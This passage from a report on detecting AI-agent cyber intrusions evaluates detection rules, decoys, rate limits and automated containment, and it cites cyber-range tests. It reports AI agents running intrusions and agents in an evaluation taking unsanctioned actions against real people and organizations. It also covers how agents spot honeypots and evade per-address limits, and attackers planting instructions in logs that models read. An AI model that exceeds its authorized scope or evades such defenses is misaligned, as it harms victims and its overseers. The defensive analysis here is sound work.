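| Chaining several stages together | GTG-1002 | The model provider; the victim can see the stages but not who linked them |
| Choosing new targets | The DeepSeek agent | Researchers with access to the attacker's server; no single victim |
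| Changing plans after a result | JADEPUFFER | The victim, if it recorded the commands |
| Working without human approval | Hugging Face | The organization that ran the agents |

ATT&CK could add a category for these behaviors even though victims often can't see them, since it already has techniques for things that happen outside the victim's network, such as buying tools and developing malware. The greater danger is that analysts would apply the label inconsistently. In the marimo case, Clark might have labeled the whole later stage as autonomous, while a more cautious analyst would have left the label off. If many analysts used the label for any fast attack, counts of agent-run intrusions would rise even if the number of agents stayed the same.

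Orchestration also fits awkwardly among the techniques because it describes how many actions relate to one another. It probably belongs at the level of the whole campaign. A campaign entry could record who chose the steps, which decisions a person approved, how long the operation took and what evidence supports each answer. For GTG-1002, it would record that Claude chose most of the tactical steps, that people approved the main transitions, and that the evidence came from the model provider. For JADEPUFFER, it would record that an agent was inferred from the victim's telemetry and that the operator's part is unknown. These fields would be compatible with Anthropic's request for cross-cutting categories and would not change the existing techniques.

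## Which detection rules still work

Companies label their detection rules, as well as incidents, with ATT&CK techniques, and many judge their defenses by how many techniques their rules cover. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense did a case study of 144 rules for Windows security logs, written in Sigma, a common format for sharing detection rules. It found that a rule's label does not show how much of the technique the rule detects, or how well. A second part of the study, on the Chinese state-backed group Volt Typhoon, shows how high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in what the rules detect.

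### What a green cell can hide

*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) explains the method behind the case study. A technique usually has several "implementations", or ways of carrying it out that differ in what happens on the machine. For example, an intruder who wants Windows to run a program at a set time can use a command, a script or a direct change to the system's settings. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, its coverage is 2/8, but the cell on its map is as green as it would be at 8/8. Like the earlier version of *Summiting the Pyramid*, the method also accounts for evasion and false alarms.

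Rules with partial coverage are more likely to detect an intruder who fails and tries other approaches than one who succeeds at once. Suppose an intruder tries the eight ways in random order. If the first one works, the rules detect it 25% of the time. If two fail and the third works, the chance that the rules detect at least one attempt is 1 − (6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6), or about 64%. Real coverage may be lower than 25%, because the catalog contains only known implementations.

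Many rules have faults unrelated to AI. Markovic (2026), in *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*, reports on research in which 47% of 14,652 detections needed fixing.

### Agents against live defenders

The best way to find out whether rules catch agents is to run agents against a monitored network, but few researchers have done so. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks built for attack exercises. It described the two ranges it was using in May 2026 as "undefended". A version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range the institute had built. Completing a range shows that a model can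 carry out the attack, but not whether a security team would have noticed.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, did add defenders. Their attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was also an AI agent, running on either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini. It could read the network's monitoring system, had passwords for every machine and started 30 minutes before the attacker. One range imitated a company's network, and the other imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency:

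| Range | Defender | Time to detection | Machines lost | Length of attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | None | – | 11 | 4 h 11 min |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | 6 | 12 h 9 min |
| Company | alias2-mini | About 20 minutes | 11 | 4 h 45 min |
| Two organizations | None | – | 16 | About 48 hours, over several sessions |
| Two organizations | Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | 0 | 6 h 53 min |
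| Two organizations | alias2-mini | Missed the actual attack | 0 | 4 h 39 min |

The defender noticed the attack in three of the four defended runs but stopped it in only one of those three. On the two-organization range, the Opus defender saw 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes and had contained the attacker 16 minutes later. On the company range, both defenders detected the attacker but still lost.

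The last row shows that a good result doesn't mean the detection rules worked. The alias2-mini defender wrote rules for Windows techniques while the attacker used Linux tools, and it watched the internal network while the attack happened at the edge. It still lost nothing, mainly because the two organizations already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts.

Each combination had only one run, so these figures are a rough guide. The zeros on the two-organization range are less impressive than they look, because even with no defense, the attacker had taken only three machines there in its first four hours.

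The other tests found similar results but do not report detection rates. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that frontier agents triggered honeypots and left warning signals when they met active defenses. In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026) used other models to judge records of attacks by eight models. None of the eight both completed the task and stayed discreet in more than 54% of runs.

Agents may not stay this noisy. In *One breach, please, and make no mistakes*, Kramarz (2026) compares most public agent attacks to penetration tests, which are noisy because the testers aren't trying to hide. He considers the noise a property of the current generation of agents and expects it to decrease. Rules that detect noise may therefore lose value sooner than rules that detect actions an intruder has to take.

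### Signatures of known operators

Signatures rely on a group continuing to use certain files, tools or servers, and on others not using them. Agents make both less likely. The Russian group GTG-20006 had agents rebuild its malware after security products detected it, and the ARTEX framework has given criminals and a state-linked group the same tools. Signatures of the model or harness, where defenders can get them, identify software that many operators share.

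Signatures still work against anything that repeats itself, such as a worm or the AI-written mining script that Darktrace caught. They take few resources to run and rarely flag legitimate work. Defenders should keep them for blocking known tools, but a session that matches no signature may still be malicious, and a match doesn't prove who is behind it.

### Limits per source address

Rules that count requests or logins from each network address assume that an attacker works from one address or a few. The marimo intruder broke that assumption by spreading 12 requests over 11 addresses. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' attacker mostly did work from one address or a few. On the two-organization range, the defender blocked the attacker's address on the firewalls and mail servers, and the attacker spent the next six hours failing to get around the block.

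On the company range, the Opus defender also blocked the attacker's address, after counting 6,192 password guesses. The attacker still won, because the defender had changed the passwords on most of the network but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. Blocking an address is therefore a useful first response to an attacker who sends a lot of traffic, but it doesn't show that the attacker has gone. Counting requests per account as well would catch some attackers who spread their traffic, since they may use one stolen account from many addresses.

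### Counts of repeated failures

A rule that counts failed logins depends on the intruder guessing passwords repeatedly. Agents sometimes do this, as the 6,192 attempts show, so the rule still catches ordinary password guessing. It is much weaker against an agent that reads the error and fixes its cause. JADEPUFFER's agent failed once to log in to its new account and got in 42 seconds later.

A better version of the rule would count different failures that share an account or a target within a few minutes, such as the 15 varied attempts on one administrator's credentials in the tests by Mamun and colleagues. But it would raise more false alarms, since a programmer setting up a new service can easily produce five different errors in five minutes.

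### Working hours and session length

Baselines compare activity with what is normal. They can fail in different ways depending on whose habits they describe.

A baseline of an attacker's habits, such as a group's usual working hours, is now poor evidence because agents don't need weekends off, as Kramarz points out. An agent that waits for its operator's approval may still be active only during office hours, but defenders can't rely on that.

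A baseline of the account's habits is more useful because it doesn't depend on who the intruder is. If an accountant's login has never been active at 3 a.m., activity at that hour deserves a check whether a person or an agent is responsible. This rule would miss an intruder who happens to work during the day. It is also less useful for employees who leave their own agents running overnight, because night activity is normal for their accounts.

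Session length is less reliable than either. The marimo intruder's eight sessions on the gateway server took 113 seconds in total, while the Hugging Face intrusion lasted 4.5 days. A rule that flags long sessions would miss the marimo intruder, and one that flags very short sessions would also flag many scheduled jobs.

### Rules tied to the attacker's objective

An intruder who wants a database has to read it, and one who wants to move further usually needs credentials. Rules that watch for these actions depend only on the attacker having to perform them, and an AI agent has to perform them just as a person does. Unit 42's ten-hour intruder, the marimo intruder and the Hugging Face agents all collected credentials, though their goals were quite different. Mamun and colleagues found that their agents' attempts to read stored credentials left traces that correspond directly to what standard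 security products record, but they did not measure how often those products would raise an alert.

A check of this kind worked on real agents at AISI. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine evaluation. The team found that in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. These figures don't show how often the check detects misbehavior, or how long the transfers had gone on before someone noticed them.

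The single-event rules most likely to keep working are those that alert on reading credentials or copying a database, provided each rule has a list of the programs and accounts that normally do so. Without that list, password managers and backup programs would also trigger alerts. The main limit on these rules is timing. Copying a small database can take seconds, so the theft may be over before anyone can respond. An alert on reading credentials comes earlier and leaves more time.

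### Links between events that share a credential

In the marimo intrusion, someone retrieved a login key from the cloud account and used it on the gateway server less than four minutes later. Either event alone could have been legitimate, but together they were suspicious if the key's usual user had not retrieved it, or if the key had never been used from that kind of address.

A rule that links a theft to later activity assumes that the intruder will use what it stole. Agents fit this assumption very well because they rely heavily on reusing earlier results. The link also holds regardless of the intruder's speed, its tools or the number of addresses it works from. Cardiet observed that each step of the ten-hour intrusion could pass as authorized when viewed alone, which is a strong argument for rules of this type.

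These rules are harder to build than the others because the company has to keep records from several systems, and those records have to identify each credential in the same way. If dozens of programs share a service account, the link can be meaningless. The incident reports show that the links could have been found, but not how many legitimate logins would have matched the same rule. On present evidence, this is the most promising kind of rule for a company that has the records, though nobody has yet measured how well it works against agents.

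### Decoys

A decoy can be a false password, file or server that no employee needs. Defenders who use one assume that an intruder can't tell it from the real thing and will be curious about it. *AgentCyberRange* found that agents do trigger honeypots, and ARTEMIS would probably be easy to catch this way because it follows every promising lead. But the test that Pasquini and colleagues cite shows that a suitably prompted agent can recognize most open-source honeypots.

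Decoys that fit their surroundings may be harder to recognize. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a language model reads an application's source code before the application goes online and plans decoys to match. When a visitor's behavior confirms an attack, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. An attack can fully succeed there without touching the real system, so the defense can work even if the real application has an unpatched flaw. The study distinguishes between decoys that only make attacks harder, which would reduce successful attacks on both copies, and decoys that redirect the attacker, which would let attacks succeed on the isolated copy while leaving the real one intact.

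If the router mistook a customer for an attacker, it would send the customer to the decoy copy too, and any order placed there would not be processed. With a simple alarm, such as a planted password, false alarms are unlikely because almost no legitimate user has a reason to use it. Decoy alerts are therefore among the few that deserve an immediate response. An untouched decoy, however, is weak evidence that no attacker is present.

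### Ten intrusions in a million sessions

A rule can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because almost everything on a network is legitimate. In this invented example, a company records one million sessions in a day, and 10 of them are hostile. Its rule flags 99% of the hostile sessions and 0.1% of the legitimate ones:

| | Sessions | Share flagged | Alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
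| Hostile | 10 | 99% | About 10 |
| Legitimate | 999,990 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |

About 1% of the alerts point to real attacks. If an analyst needs eight minutes to judge each alert, as in the earlier response-time example, the day's alerts take about 135 hours, or a full day's work for 17 analysts.

Detecting every hostile session would add one true alert every ten days, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would remove about 900 false alerts a day. Requiring a second, equally accurate rule to fire as well could do even better. If the two rules' mistakes were independent, about 10 true alerts and one false alert would remain each day. But mistakes are rarely independent, and if the same backup program triggered both rules, so that the second repeated half of the first's false alerts, 500 would remain. Combining rules helps most when they measure different things, such as a shared credential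 and access to a decoy.

False alarms can hide a real attack even when the detection rules work. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes a test in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA attacked two critical infrastructure organizations at the same time, using the same human red team and the same plan. One security team caught the first malicious program and never took more than 20 minutes to disconnect an infected machine. The other team responded to nothing, because the real alerts were lost among thousands of false ones. The red team eventually read that team's email to see whether anyone had noticed. It took over the whole Windows network at both organizations, so even a two-minute response to one machine did not prevent the takeover.

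### Agents that are supposed to be there

Detecting an agent is not enough to identify an attack, because agents also do legitimate work. Programmers use coding agents that run commands, read error messages and try again within seconds. Some organizations have agents attack their own systems to find weaknesses. AISI spent two weeks doing this with several frontier models on a test version of its research platform, and the models helped it find a misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. An agent doing such work can leave much the same traces as an intruder, because it is looking for the same weaknesses.

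Suppose that the company's own agents run 5,000 of the million sessions and that agents also run all 10 hostile sessions. A detector that identified every agent without error would flag 5,010 sessions, and only 10 of them (0.2%) would be attacks. That is a smaller share than the imperfect attack rule above achieves.

Unit 42 advises defenders to look for structured Markdown notes, cached Python files and paired folders, which the agents in its ten-hour case left behind. A legitimate coding agent can leave the same traces on a programmer's laptop every day, so they are more informative on a database server, where nobody should be writing software.

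An agent detector is still useful for taking inventory of a company's agents. Canale and Soulis built theirs to find agents that employees run without permission, and it separately reports other AI software, such as programs that call a model but have no tools. If a company knows which agents it has, it can give each one its own account and a list of systems it may use. The security team can then set an alert for when an agent uses a system that isn't on its list, instead of for every fast session.

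Authorized agents should not be completely exempt from the rules. The agents AISI caught in July were part of its own evaluation, and OpenAI's staff traced the port probes in June to an authorized test before deciding to let the run continue.

### Advice on behavioral loops

After its ten-hour case, Unit 42 recommended hunting for "behavioral loops", such as bursts of requests, parallel logins, rapid switches between refused and accepted requests, and sudden use of AI models by an account with no reason to use them.

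The advice fits what agents do. JADEPUFFER's corrected login would have looked like a refusal quickly followed by a success, and the use of AI models from an unexpected account is specific enough to be rare. Bursts and parallel logins are much less specific, since ordinary software produces both all day.

Unit 42 gives no thresholds or false alarm rates for any of these signs, so each company has to choose its own limits. The speeds in vendors' reports are poor substitutes because they describe attacks, and a threshold also has to be tested on legitimate work. These include Unit 42's median of 1.4 seconds between an agent's commands and CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes. The login limit in *SENTINEL-RL* is meant for password attacks, not agents, and the 1.7-second limit in *LLM Agent Honeypot* did not separate agents from ordinary bots. Until someone publishes a validated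 threshold, a company would do better to measure its own automation for a few weeks and set limits from that.

### Revoking everything at once

Unit 42 also recommends "synchronized containment", in which an automated procedure simultaneously cancels credentials, ends open sessions, freezes the software build pipeline and isolates cloud accounts, to close every way back into the network before an attacking agent can use one.

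The case for this response is convincing when an intrusion is confirmed, although it rests on one vendor's experience and Unit 42 does not report a test of it. For an unconfirmed alert, it is the most disruptive response possible, because it stops every programmer's work and may cut off customers.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* shows that an automatic defender can badly misjudge the disruption it causes. On a practice network of 30 machines, an attacker captured 20 of 30 targets when unopposed and none when defenders protected every machine. But the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The test counted this as a complete success because it measured only what the attacker captured. In a real company, the defenders would have caused an outage before the attacker did any damage.

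How often an automatic system would act wrongly depends on how well it checks alerts first. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent for incident response on 794 cases built from 129 patterns of real incidents. The agent recognized 97.1% of true alerts but rejected only 73.4% of false ones. If it performed equally well on the invented company's alerts and isolated a machine for each alert it judged true, it would act correctly about 10 times a day and wrongly about 266 times. Automatic isolation would then be worthwhile only if stopping an intrusion prevented about 28 times as much loss as a wrong shutdown caused.

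When a response causes little disruption, a company may well be able to tolerate many false alarms. Making a user log in again takes a minute, so a company can do it hundreds of times to stop one thief. Isolating a hospital's patient records is far more disruptive. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* proposes a design in which language models investigate and recommend actions, fixed rules decide which small actions may run automatically, and a person approves anything with a large effect. The decision stays outside the model partly because an attacker can plant instructions in the logs that the model reads. The design is an untested proposal, and the paper recommends starting with simulated data and measuring how often the system would take an unsafe action.

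Requiring approval brings back the delay that automation was supposed to remove. For the most valuable systems, a barrier that is always in place, such as branch protection, means defenders don't have to choose between responding late and responding wrongly.

Defenders also need a way to undo automatic responses. Four hours into the attack on the company range, the alias2-mini defender changed the login settings on its own machine and permanently locked itself out. The attacker had already copied the network's password records, so the lockout did not decide the outcome, but it left no defender to respond to anything that followed. A company that automates containment should keep at least one administrator account and one means of communication that the automatic system cannot shut off.
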